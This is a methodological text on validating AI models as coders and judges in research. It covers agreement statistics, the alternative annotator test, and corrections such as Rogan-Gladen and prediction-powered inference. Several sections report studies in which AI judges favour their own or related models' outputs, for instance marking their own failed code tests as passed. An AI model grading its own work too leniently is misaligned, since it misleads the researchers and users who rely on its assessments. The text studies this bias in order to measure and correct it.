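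Similar training is only one possible cause of the judges' shared mistakes. Some criteria and replies were harder than others, and difficult material produces shared mistakes even among coders with nothing else in common. The two people may also have been wrong where the judges were right. Whatever the cause, three judges provide less evidence than three independent opinions would.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 AI models grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers, 12 written by people and three by Claude 4.6 Opus. All graders worked from the same question, grading regulation and model answer. Three of the AI graders, chosen in advance for closer testing, agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.77) than the examiners did (0.36).

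Nearly all of this gap came from three answers to one question. Each answer reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation does not specify how to grade that. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave scores of 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. On the remaining 12 answers, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the three AI graders.

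None of the 26 AI graders consistently adopted the strict reading. For 22 of them, the average grade across the three answers was at or near the level of the two lenient examiners, and these 22 included models of every size, developer and price range in the test. Picking AI coders from different companies therefore produced a narrower range of readings than the three examiners did. The three closely tested models also differed from the lenient examiners on one of the disputed answers, where all three models gave the middle grade of "acceptable", which no examiner had chosen.

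The strict examiner was not necessarily right, so this is evidence that the AI graders shared a reading, not that they shared an error. It also comes from only three answers and one dissenting examiner. If a third of all examiners were strict, and AI graders varied as examiners do, the chance that none of 26 AI graders would be strict is below one in 30,000. But if only one examiner in 20 were strict, that chance would be about one in four, and the absence of strict AI graders would not be surprising.

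AI graders also tended to differ from the examiners in the same direction on undisputed answers. The examiners gave one such answer 5, 6 and 6, while the three closely tested models gave it 7.5, 8 and 9. In the published scores for the 12 undisputed answers, the correlation between any two of these models' differences from the examiners' average was between 0.44 and 0.69. Part of that correlation would exist even if the models' errors were unrelated, because an error in the examiners' average shifts every model's difference in the same direction.

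Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that a team that picks the AI coder with the highest agreement with a human panel will tend to pick one that shares the majority's reading, and will screen out one that shares the minority's. The chosen coder then makes the majority reading look more settled than it is.

Still, a label that several AI coders share and people reject is not always a mistake. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the education expert who compared code sets preferred the human set only about half the time. That is a reason to have someone reread the texts with these disputed labels before counting the labels as errors.

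### The Alternative Annotator Test

The comparisons so far do not establish how much agreement is enough for an AI coder to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal procedure for deciding this in *The alternative annotator test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. An AI coder passes if it matches a group of human coders about as well as a member of that group does.

The invented study has only two human coders. For the test, suppose a third person also codes the 200 answers for "admits uncertainty".

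1. **Leave one person out.** The team sets aside the second person's labels and uses those of the first and third people as the standard.
2. **Compare the AI coder with that person on each answer.** The one whose label matches more of the remaining people does better. The AI coder and the second person gave the same label on 175 answers, which are ties. On the other 25, both remaining people sided with the AI coder 9 times and with the second person 12 times, and they split 4 times, which again makes a tie.
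3. **Count how often each did at least as well as the other.** The AI coder did so on 188 of the 200 answers, or 0.94, which is its advantage probability for this round. The second person did so on 191, or 0.955.
4. **Allow for cost.** AI labels are much cheaper, so the AI coder may fall short by a margin that the team sets in advance, here 0.1. Its shortfall is 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.023. A significance test shows that the true shortfall is very probably below 0.1, so the AI coder wins the round.
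5. **Combine the rounds.** The team repeats the procedure with each person left out and corrects the significance tests for their number. The share of rounds that the AI coder wins is its winning rate, and it passes with a rate of 0.5 or more.

A larger margin makes the test easier to pass, and the result often depends on it. Without a margin, the AI coder in this example would have had to do significantly better than the second person, but it did slightly worse. *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), used margins of 0.15 for skilled reviewers and 0.20 for an expert, following recommendations by Calderon and colleagues.

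For a rare code, even a margin of 0.1 can be far too large. Suppose the invented code "corrects itself" applies to about 6 percent of answers. Three people code a random sample of 200 and agree perfectly on 12 true cases, while an AI coder never marks the code at all. The AI coder does worse than the left-out person on only those 12 answers, a shortfall of 0.06, which is significantly below 0.1 in every round. It would pass with a winning rate of 1 despite missing every case. A team with rare codes should check sensitivity before relying on this test, or compare whole sets of codes, as Parikh did.

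Parikh ran the test on his fifty transcripts with a margin of 0.1, using Jaccard similarity to measure how closely two sets of codes matched. With the people's original labels as the standard, four of the six AI coders passed, each winning all three rounds with advantage probabilities of 0.72 to 0.81. When he instead used the labels from after he had ruled on the disagreements, none of the six passed, but their majority vote won two of the three rounds.

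The AI coders' labels were the same in both versions of the test, but they had to match a much higher level of human agreement after adjudication. Before adjudication, whichever person Parikh left out often agreed poorly with the other two, so an AI coder could easily do as well. Afterward, each left-out person agreed closely with the others.

The second version is also less fair to the AI coders than it looks, because Parikh's rulings had shaped all three sets of adjudicated labels, so leaving out one set did not remove an independent reader. His rulings had also moved the human labels towards the AI majority, but the individual AI coders still failed.

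Neither verdict shows whether the labels are correct. The first is good evidence that four of these models could replace one of three briefly trained readers without making the group less consistent. But the test gets easier as people agree less, so readers who agree at 0.46 set a low standard, and a vague codebook would lower it further. The second shows that no single AI coder matched Parikh's rulings as consistently as three sets of labels that already included those rulings. A team that uses the test should run it on the original labels and report the agreement among people beside the verdict.

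Whether an AI judge passes the test can also depend on who wrote the texts. Nagl and colleagues had five reviewers grade 45 solutions to law-exam problems, with three reviewers per solution. Models wrote 15 of the solutions, and people wrote the rest, some with AI help. On the human-written solutions, two of the six AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed with a winning rate of 0.60 each. A variant of the test used the grades of each problem's author as the only standard. GPT-5.4 mini again passed on the human-written solutions with 0.60, but its winning rate fell to 0 on the model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues report that the rate fell for all six judges.

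Studies of model outputs can't assume that an AI coder validated on human texts will do as well on model-written ones. The correlation between GPT-5.4 mini's grades and the reviewers' average fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.64 on model-written ones. But the sample of 15 model-written solutions is too small to establish how large the drop is, and the lower figure has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. An AI judge could also lose every round for lack of data, because it wins a round only if the evidence is statistically significant. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 texts per human coder, while the reviewers in this study had between 7 and 21 each. Even the passing rate of 0.60 has an interval from 0.15 to 0.95.

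## When the AI coder has a stake in the result

The AI coder in the invented study comes from the same company as model B. Its kappa of 0.70 with the first person is calculated across both models' answers, so it can't show whether the coder treats the two models alike. The table below splits the same 200 answers by model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both the person and the AI coder marked the answer | 16 | 19 |
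| Only the person marked it | 4 | 1 |
| Only the AI coder marked it | 4 | 12 |
| Neither marked it | 76 | 68 |
| Share with the code, according to the person | 20% | 20% |
| Share with the code, according to the AI coder | 20% | 31% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The person marked 20 of each model's 100 answers as admitting uncertainty. On A's answers, the AI coder made eight errors, four extra marks and four missed ones, so its total was also 20. On B's, it made 13 errors, 12 of them extra marks, so its total was 31. Anyone who saw only the AI coder's totals would conclude that B admits uncertainty 11 percentage points more often than A, which is false if the person's labels are right.

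The kappas of 0.75 and 0.66 give little sign of bias. Both count as substantial on the Landis and Koch scale, and each is uncertain by about 0.17 either way, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Since kappa ignores the direction of errors, the team should also compare the AI coder's share with the person's for each model. The AI coder adds nothing to A's share and 11 points to B's, and the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 20 points. Some bias towards B is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

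The team can use the human sample to correct for the gap, but the table does not show what caused it. The coder may code answers that resemble its own more leniently. Or B may hedge in a way that any AI coder would misread, for instance with general caveats that the codebook excludes. In that case, a coder from another company would make the same errors.

### Four conflicts

When a model codes its own answers or those of a related model, the risk is statistical bias, meaning that the coder's errors differ depending on which model wrote the answer. Anyone with good reference labels can measure this difference. The coder can be biased without having a motive, since it may accept a mistaken answer simply because it would have made the same mistake.

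A developer that evaluates its own product has an incentive problem. It chooses the codebook, the AI coder and the results to publish, and it gains commercially from some choices. Even if every label is accurate, the company behind B could have picked "admits uncertainty" because it knew that B does this often, or it could publish the comparison only if B wins. A human review sample would not reveal either. The company could also try several AI coders and publish the result most favorable to B. If it tried five equally accurate coders, and the measured gap between A and B varied independently from coder to coder with a standard deviation of 3 points, this would add about 3.5 points to B's lead on average.

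Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a developer's evaluation with some safeguards, tested whether six models treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Since two rivals scored slightly higher than the Claude models, the grader is unlikely to have strongly favored Claude. A bias of a few points could still account for much of Claude's six-point lead over GPT-5.

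Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 was under test too, but it comes from a competitor, so any self-preference would favor its own answers rather than Claude's. Shen, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1*, report a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' ratings of even-handedness. This is limited evidence against self-preference, because the correlation would hardly change if Claude rated every Claude answer a few points too high. The results for each model are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4, which neither company makes. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a response that seemed helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. On these prompts, the graders' different readings of the criterion seem to have mattered more than self-preference.

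Adding another grader can't test the choice of criterion. Anthropic defined even-handedness, trained Claude towards that definition and then measured models against it, which gives Claude an advantage over models trained towards a different idea of neutrality. Anthropic has released the method, so outsiders can rerun it with a different grader or definition. OpenAI is in a similar position with HealthBench, its benchmark of medical conversations, because the reference judge is also an OpenAI model.

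Both kinds of problem arise when a codebook's author supplies the reference labels. The AI coder's instructions contain the author's reading of the codes, and the author wants the study to succeed. In the study of medical answers, the author, Afrasyab, was the third rater, decided which altered prompts were fair tests, and founded the company that paid for the work. Afrasyab's labels matched those of the stricter independent clinician on 47 of 50 answers, but the two independent clinicians matched each other on 37, so the majority label mostly reflects the stricter view.

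Finally, an AI that helped write a study may also be one of its coders. Parikh discloses that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 helped run the coding, build the analysis and draft the text. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the six AI coders, as was Claude Haiku 4.5. The results favor Anthropic, whose models gave way in 8 percent of conversations in the first set of scenes and 7 percent in the second, compared with 22 and 34 percent for all models.

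This conflict is mainly about trust. A model that helps with the analysis may overlook the same things as a related model that codes, and removing Claude's labels would not undo any influence Claude had on the analysis. Parikh says the research questions and interpretation are his own. His published labels and scripts would let another team repeat the analysis without Claude.

### Self-preference on criteria a program can check

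Researchers can show that a judge wrongly favors its own answers only if they know which answers deserve credit. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore used tasks that a program can check. In one task, twelve models wrote code for 177 programming problems, and each model then judged, for every program, whether it would pass each of its tests. Running the code showed which tests each program passed.

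The researchers define a judge's overestimation rate as the share of a program's failed tests that the judge marks as passed. They divide the judge's rate on its own programs by its average rate on programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In the invented study, the AI coder wrongly applied the code to 12 of the 80 answers from B that lacked it and 4 of the 80 from A, so its ratio is 3.

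| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 1.9% | 20 | 36 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% | 1.8 | 13 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78% | 58% | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 51% | 1.0 | 1 point |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 point |

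GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high because it made very few errors on other models' programs, though its error rate on its own failures was also substantial, at 38% (128 out of 337). A ratio alone is a poor guide to the size of a bias. For example, Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio than GPT-oss-120B but a larger gap between its two error rates.

The effect on a published score also depends on how many failures the judge could overlook. GPT-5's programs failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, so the 128 false passes would add just over 2 points to its pass rate, which could still decide a close ranking. Across all programs, GPT-5's verdicts were correct 97 percent of the time, more often than any other judge's, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden the problem.

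In the invented study, the coder is a different model related to B. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the program came from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as when it came from an unrelated model. Using a different model from the same company would not have removed the bias here.

Part of the effect could be due to difficulty, because a capable model's mistakes may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 against Qwen 3 235B, so difficulty seems to explain some of the original ratio of 20, but not all. The intervals are wide, from 3 to 13 against Claude, and should be wider still because they treat each test as separate evidence. A problem had 32 tests on average, and one faulty program can fail many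 of them.

The results were weaker on a second checkable task, in which answers had to follow simple instructions such as using no commas. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5 broke so few instructions that its ratio could be anything from 0.5 to 2.5.

No program can check most of HealthBench's criteria, such as those on how an answer communicates. For these, the researchers used the majority vote of five AI judges from different model families as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that Gemma 3 4B scored itself too high by nearly 11 points on a 100-point scale, GPT-5 by about 4.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear bias, and Gemma 3 12B scored itself 2 points too low.

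The 11-point shift comes from Gemma 3 4B, a weak judge that matched the panel less often than any other model and also scored GPT-5 more than 12 points too low. GPT-5's smaller shift is more worrying because people are more likely to use it as a judge. However, all these figures measure distance from a panel of AI judges, and physicians might have agreed with either the panel or the individual judge. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and had no clear effect on criteria about hedging, which are closest to "admits uncertainty".

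### Preference that is deserved, and preference that is only guessing

A judge that rates its own answers higher than other models' may be accurate. GPT-5's programs passed 94 percent of their tests, more than any other model's, so an accurate judge has to pass them more often than the others. If the person in the invented study had found admissions of uncertainty in 31 of B's answers, the AI coder's 31 percent would have been correct.

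Even when a judge wrongly prefers its own answer, the reason may not be that it wrote the answer. A judge's own wrong answers come from questions it found hard, where its verdicts may be little better than guesses. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on judges that had to pick the better of two answers. They measured how strongly a judge favored its own answer when it was the worse of the two, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

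On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5 percent, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65 percent and other models' about 42 percent, a difference of 23 points. Without this comparison, both models would have appeared to prefer their own answers, though the smaller one had almost no such preference.

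Across tests on 37,448 pairs of answers, about half of the results that earlier methods would have reported as self-preference lost statistical significance. Measured self-preference fell by about 90 percent on average. Most of what earlier studies measured may therefore have been poor judgment on hard questions.

These tests used older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and AI judges supplied the verdicts counted as correct for the open-ended tasks. The substitute answer was known only to be worse than the same competing answer, possibly by a different margin. Choosing between two answers is also a different task from marking codes one at a time. Pombal and colleagues compared the two methods on simple instructions and found considerably stronger self-preference when judges chose between answers.

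The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Pombal and colleagues also compare a judge's errors on its own work with its errors on other models' work. They also check tests that two models had both failed, which is close to the control that Roytburg and colleagues use. In both studies, many judges show little or no self-preference, and some of the more capable ones show a lot. A team can't tell in advance which kind its coder is, so it has to test that coder on the models whose outputs it will code.

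### A test with four judges and two clinicians

Afrasyab's study used the same four models as subjects and judges. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 50 of the shortened HealthBench conversations, and then each model judged all 200 answers. An answer failed if it gave confident advice as though nothing were missing.

When GPT-5.5 alone judged its own conversations, its failure rate was 14 percent, the second-best result. Its failure rate averaged 30 percent across the other three judges, which would have placed it third.

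General leniency explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5 passed 86 percent of its own answers, 16 points more than the other judges did. But it also passed other models' answers at a rate about 5 points higher than the other judges did. Subtracting those 5 points leaves a bonus of about 11 points for its own answers. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

To test whether chance could produce this pattern, Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with every other possible pairing. Four judges and four models allow only 24 pairings, and the real one showed the strongest association, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. That is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and it is the lowest p-value this test could give, however large the bias. Afrasyab added this analysis after reviewers had commented on the study. GPT-5.5's bonus is not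 statistically significant by itself.

The clinicians labeled only 12 or 13 answers per model, too few to determine whether GPT-5.5 was wrong about its own answers. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both.

All four AI judges passed 31 of the answers that the clinicians checked, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of these and the more lenient one about a sixth. Comparing AI judges with each other can reveal that one of them favors related models, but not that all of them are too lenient.

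### Hiding the models' names

The easiest precaution is to remove the model's name from each answer before coding. Parikh's six AI coders, five of which were also models under study, received transcripts with coded identifiers and no model or company names. A team should also check for answers in which a model names itself or its developer.

Hiding names doesn't prevent a model from recognizing its own style. Pombal and colleagues didn't tell the judges who had written each answer, so all the self-preference they found arose without names. They also asked nine of the judges to guess which answers were their own. On the programming task, the overestimation ratio was 1.9 for a judge's own programs that it recognized and 0.7 for those it didn't. Recognition may not be the cause, since a program that looks familiar may also contain the kind of mistake the judge tends to make, but removing names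 wouldn't help in either case.

Extra reasoning did not lower the judge's ratio either. On simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio stayed about the same, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 1.0 to about 1.6 even though its accuracy improved from 84 to 92 percent.

### Using coders from several developers

A majority vote among coders from different developers dilutes any one coder's bias. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on the programming task with the majority vote of five judges, the ratio fell from 20 to 4 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The vote made no clear difference on simple instructions. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of model families, so adding a weak coder for variety may not reduce the bias.

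In Afrasyab's study, the ranking of the four models was the same with all four judges as with any three of them. It changed only when GPT-5.5 was the sole judge. But the panel did not clearly agree with the clinicians better than a single judge did. Kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.39 for a majority vote that excluded the judge from each model's own developer, 0.26 for GPT-5.5 alone and 0.55 for Grok alone, with wide, overlapping intervals.

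A panel can also favor the companies that have coders on it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each had two of Parikh's six coders, while Meta and the other developers had none. If both of a developer's coders favored its models, those models would need only one more mark to reach his threshold of three.

### Leaving out each developer's coders

Researchers can test for this by repeating the analysis without a developer's coders. For each model, Afrasyab removed only the scores from the judge made by the same developer. This left each model with a different set of three judges, so a model that lost an unusually lenient judge would look worse for that reason alone. Afrasyab therefore treats the result as a sensitivity check, not a corrected ranking.

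Parikh instead rebuilt the labels three times, each time removing both of one developer's coders (Anthropic's, Google's or OpenAI's) from the whole study. He counted a code when at least two of the remaining four coders marked it. Removing the coders from the whole study kept the standard the same for every model.

For each code, he then recalculated the share of the variation between models that their developer accounts for. Random shuffling would produce a share of about 0.16. For "held and empathized", which Anthropic's models show most often, the share was 0.59 with all six coders and 0.57 without Anthropic's. For "held and cited itself", the code on which Google's models stood out, it was 0.52 with all coders and 0.47 without Google's. "Folded and warned" changed the most, falling from 0.58 to 0.43 without Google's coders. All six codes that had differed by developer still did so in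 every recalculation.

This is good evidence that the differences don't come from coders favoring their own developer's models. All six coders could still share an error, such as reading Claude's usual phrasing as empathy where people would not.

The same approach would help in the invented study, where an AI coder from a third company could cheaply label all 2,000 answers. If it found no gap between A and B, the original coder's relationship to B would probably explain the 11 points. If it also put B well ahead, B's wording would probably be misleading AI coders in general, or the person might have missed real admissions. Someone would then need to reread the 12 answers from B that the original coder marked and the person did not.

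### Searching for fixed phrases

A simple text search applies the same rule to every answer, whichever model wrote it. Parikh counted phrases in which a model refers to itself, and the counts correlated at 0.75 with how often the AI coders marked "held and cited itself". Google's models stood out on this measure too. These results are useful support for the code because people applied it so inconsistently.

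A phrase list can still favor a model by accident. If the hypothetical team searched for "I'm not sure" and "this may be wrong", it would undercount a model that more often writes "don't quote me on this". The search would also count phrases in stock advice that the codebook excludes. The search is most useful as a warning. If A and B used such phrases equally often but the AI coder put them 11 points apart, the team should find out what else the coder was counting.

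### Independent people

Only people who had no part in designing the study and haven't seen the AI's labels can show whether the AI coders share a bias. Parikh's two student assistants nearly meet these conditions, although he had trained them. For each developer's models, he compared their original labels and his own with the labels chosen by the majority of the AI coders.

The AI majority marked "held and empathized" on all ten of Anthropic's transcripts in the human sample. Each student marked it on nine, so the AI coders did not invent Anthropic's high rate. Parikh had marked it on only three, probably because he overlooked many cases on his first reading. If his had been the only human labels, the AI coders would have seemed to favor Anthropic heavily.

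For the codes about empathy, warnings and alternatives, the AI majority's count for each developer was at most two transcripts higher than the highest human count. The result for self-citation is less clear. The AI majority marked it on four of Google's 11 transcripts, Parikh and one student marked it on two each, and the other student never used the code. The AI coders also tended to mark it more often than people did on other developers' transcripts, so the excess was not specific to Google.

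Parikh says that fifty transcripts can rule out only a large bias towards one developer. Even if the AI coders had made no errors on Anthropic's ten transcripts, their true error rate for that developer could still be as high as about 26 percent. The main finding about empathy can hold despite an error rate that high, because Anthropic's models showed empathy in 77 percent of conversations in the first set of scenes, compared with 41 percent for the average model. Smaller differences are less secure. An undetected bias could easily produce the gap in the second set, where OpenAI's models showed empathy in 42 percent of conversations and the average was 49 percent.

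The team would need roughly 250 human-coded answers from each model to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting a false gap half as large as the one in the invented study.

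## Using the human sample to correct the published result

In the invented study's human sample, the AI coder marks 20 percent of A's answers and 31 percent of B's, while the first person marks 20 percent of each. Suppose the AI coder marks the same shares of the full collection, 200 of A's 1,000 answers and 310 of B's. The published result would then show B with an 11-point lead that the person's labels do not support. The team can use those labels to correct the figures, but the possible corrections depend on different assumptions, and one tempting shortcut makes the false lead larger.

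### How coding errors change a reported rate

The earlier formula for the share of answers that an AI coder marks applies to each model separately:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If the person's labels are right, about 200 of each model's 1,000 answers admit uncertainty. On A's answers, the AI coder has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so it finds 160 of the 200 and wrongly marks 40 of the other 800. Its total of 200 is correct. On B's answers, its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.85, so it finds 190 and wrongly marks 120, for a total of 310.

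The total for A is correct only because the true rate happens to be 20 percent. If 40 percent of A's answers admitted uncertainty, the same coder would report 35 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect coder's false positives and false negatives cancel at just one true rate, (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). That rate is 20 percent for A's answers and 75 percent for B's. A coder that is better than chance overstates lower rates and understates higher ones, so this coder would overstate B's rate at any realistic level.

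### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. It solves the equation above for the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

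The numerator subtracts the marks that the coder would make even if the code never applied. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it undoes the shrinkage caused by errors. Using separate error rates for each model, the corrected rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.20 for A and (0.31 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.20 for B.

The correction is valid if the human labels are right and the coder has the same sensitivity and specificity on the answers being corrected as on the answers that people checked. The true rate doesn't have to be the same in both sets. With a rare code, the observed rate can fall below 1 − specificity, which makes the corrected rate negative. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero.

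One test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and its error rates were estimated from a random tenth of the human votes. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero. The 95 percent intervals contained the human win rate in 95 to 99 percent of splits, but they were wide, extending about 9 to 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

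### Adding the average difference between human and AI labels

Another approach does not require sensitivity or specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general framework for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. For the rate of a yes/no code, it comes down to one line:

corrected rate = AI rate on the unchecked answers + average of (human label − AI label) in the sample

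On B's 100 sampled answers, the AI coder marked 12 that the person did not and missed one that the person marked. The average difference (person minus AI coder) is −11 points, which corrects B's rate from 31 to 20 percent. On A's answers, the AI coder's four extra marks and four misses cancel, so the rate stays at 20 percent.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami et al., 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which applies the same idea to individual answers. An unchecked answer keeps its AI label of 1 or 0. For a checked answer, the researcher subtracts the AI label from the human label, divides the difference by the answer's chance of selection (one in ten here), and adds the result to the AI label. An answer that the AI coder wrongly marked becomes 1 − 10 = −9, and one that it missed becomes 0 + 10 = 10. B's corrected labels add up to 310 − 120 + 10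 = 200, or 20 percent.

The individual values make no sense on their own, but their averages are right over repeated samples. The method is designed to let researchers use these values as the outcome in a regression. The invented team could test, for example, whether a model admits uncertainty more often on medical questions after controlling for question length. The method also works with unequal sampling. In the separate sample for "corrects itself", the same calculation gives 118 true cases, matching the earlier result from weighting. In tests on 18 text-classification tasks, the method had low bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

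Both methods require people to check a random sample of the answers under study, drawn with known probabilities, and both treat the human labels as correct. The team must also have kept the sampled answers out of prompt tuning, or the correction will be too small. The AI coder doesn't have to be accurate, and its errors don't have to follow any pattern.

The requirement that the sample come from the same answers matters when a team wants to reuse old labels. Suppose the human labels for B came from an earlier study in which half the answers admitted uncertainty. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the AI coder would have marked 55 percent of that study's answers as admitting uncertainty, an excess of 5 points instead of 11. Subtracting 5 from 31 would give 26 percent, which is too high, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 20. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in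 simulations and prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. The formula loses this advantage if the earlier answers were also easier or harder to code, because sensitivity and specificity would then have changed too. A fresh random sample of the current answers avoids both problems.

### How much precision the AI labels add

In the invented study, the corrected estimates agree but their intervals differ. The calculations in this table treat each answer as independent and use each model's own human labels for every correction.

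| Method | Weight on the AI labels for B | B's rate | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels, uncorrected | – | 31% ± 3 | 11 ± 4 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 20% ± 8 | 0 ± 11 points |
| Difference method, tuned | 0.54 | 20% ± 6 | 0 ± 8 points |
| Difference method, plain | 1 | 20% ± 7 | 0 ± 10 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | 1.25 | 20% ± 9 | 0 ± 12 points |

The uncorrected figures have the narrowest intervals and are the only wrong ones.

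The weight shows how far each method adjusts the human estimate when the AI coder marks a different share of the unchecked answers than of the sample. If the AI coder had marked 33 percent of B's unchecked answers instead of 31 percent, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would rise by 2.5 points, the plain difference estimate by 2 and the tuned one by about 1, while the human estimate would stay the same.

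The plain method is only slightly more precise than the human labels alone because the AI coder makes many errors on B's answers. The uncertainty of the human estimate comes from the variance of the person's labels, which is 0.16. The plain method replaces this with the variance of the human-minus-AI differences, which is 0.118, and adds some noise from the 900 AI labels. Its estimate from 100 human labels is therefore about as precise as one from 113 human labels alone.

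With a worse coder, the plain method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore uses the weight that makes the interval narrowest, which the team estimates from its sample. This weight is close to 0 for a useless coder and larger for a good one. For B, this narrows the interval to about 6 points either side.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule for predicting the gain from the tuned method. If there are far more AI labels than human ones, the number of human labels needed falls by roughly R², the squared correlation between human and AI labels. For a yes/no code, a team can calculate R² from the true rate *t*, the share *m* that the coder marks, and the sensitivity:

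R² = (sensitivity × t − t × m)² / [t(1 − t) × m(1 − m)]

For B this is (0.19 − 0.062)² / (0.16 × 0.214) = 0.48, and for A it is 0.56. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses a version that allows for a limited supply of answers:

effective human labels = human labels / [1 − R² × (1 − human labels / all answers)]

B's 100 human labels are then worth about 176. Coding more answers would add little, since even with 100,000 coded answers from B, the labels would be worth only 192. A better coder would help far more. One with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98 would raise R² to 0.85 and make the 100 labels worth about 420. The correction helps less with rare codes. If B admitted uncertainty in only 6 percent of its answers, the present coder's R² would be 0.23, and the 100 labels would be worth about 126.

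Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with a direct estimate from the same human labels. For the correction to do better, a coder with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.85 on both if the true rate is 50 percent, and about 0.89 if it is 20 percent, even with unlimited AI labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. These results are not evidence against the tuned difference method, which can give a poor coder less weight and so should do no worse than the human labels alone in large samples.

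### Sharing one correction between models

Because human labels are expensive, a team may want to pool the 200 labels and estimate one sensitivity and one specificity for both models. In the invented study, the pooled rates are 0.875 and 0.90. The corrected figures are (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.775 = 12.9 percent for A and (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.775 = 27.1 percent for B.

The correction has increased the false gap from 11 to 14 points, with an interval of about 9 to 20. Because it uses the same error rates for both models, it divides the observed gap by J, whether that gap comes from the models or from the coder. The difference method also fails when the sample is pooled. The AI coder's rate is 5.5 points higher than the person's across all 200 answers, and subtracting that from both models' rates leaves the gap at 11 points.

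Sharing is sound when the coder's errors depend only on whether the code truly applies, not on which model wrote the answer. Dividing the measured gap by J then recovers the true gap. To check this condition, a team needs human labels from each model, which greatly reduces how many labels sharing saves. With 25 human labels per model, the 95 percent interval for the difference in AI bias would be about 17 points either side, too wide to detect the 11-point bias in the example. With 100 labels per model, it would be about 9 points either side, and narrowing it to 5 points would take around 300.

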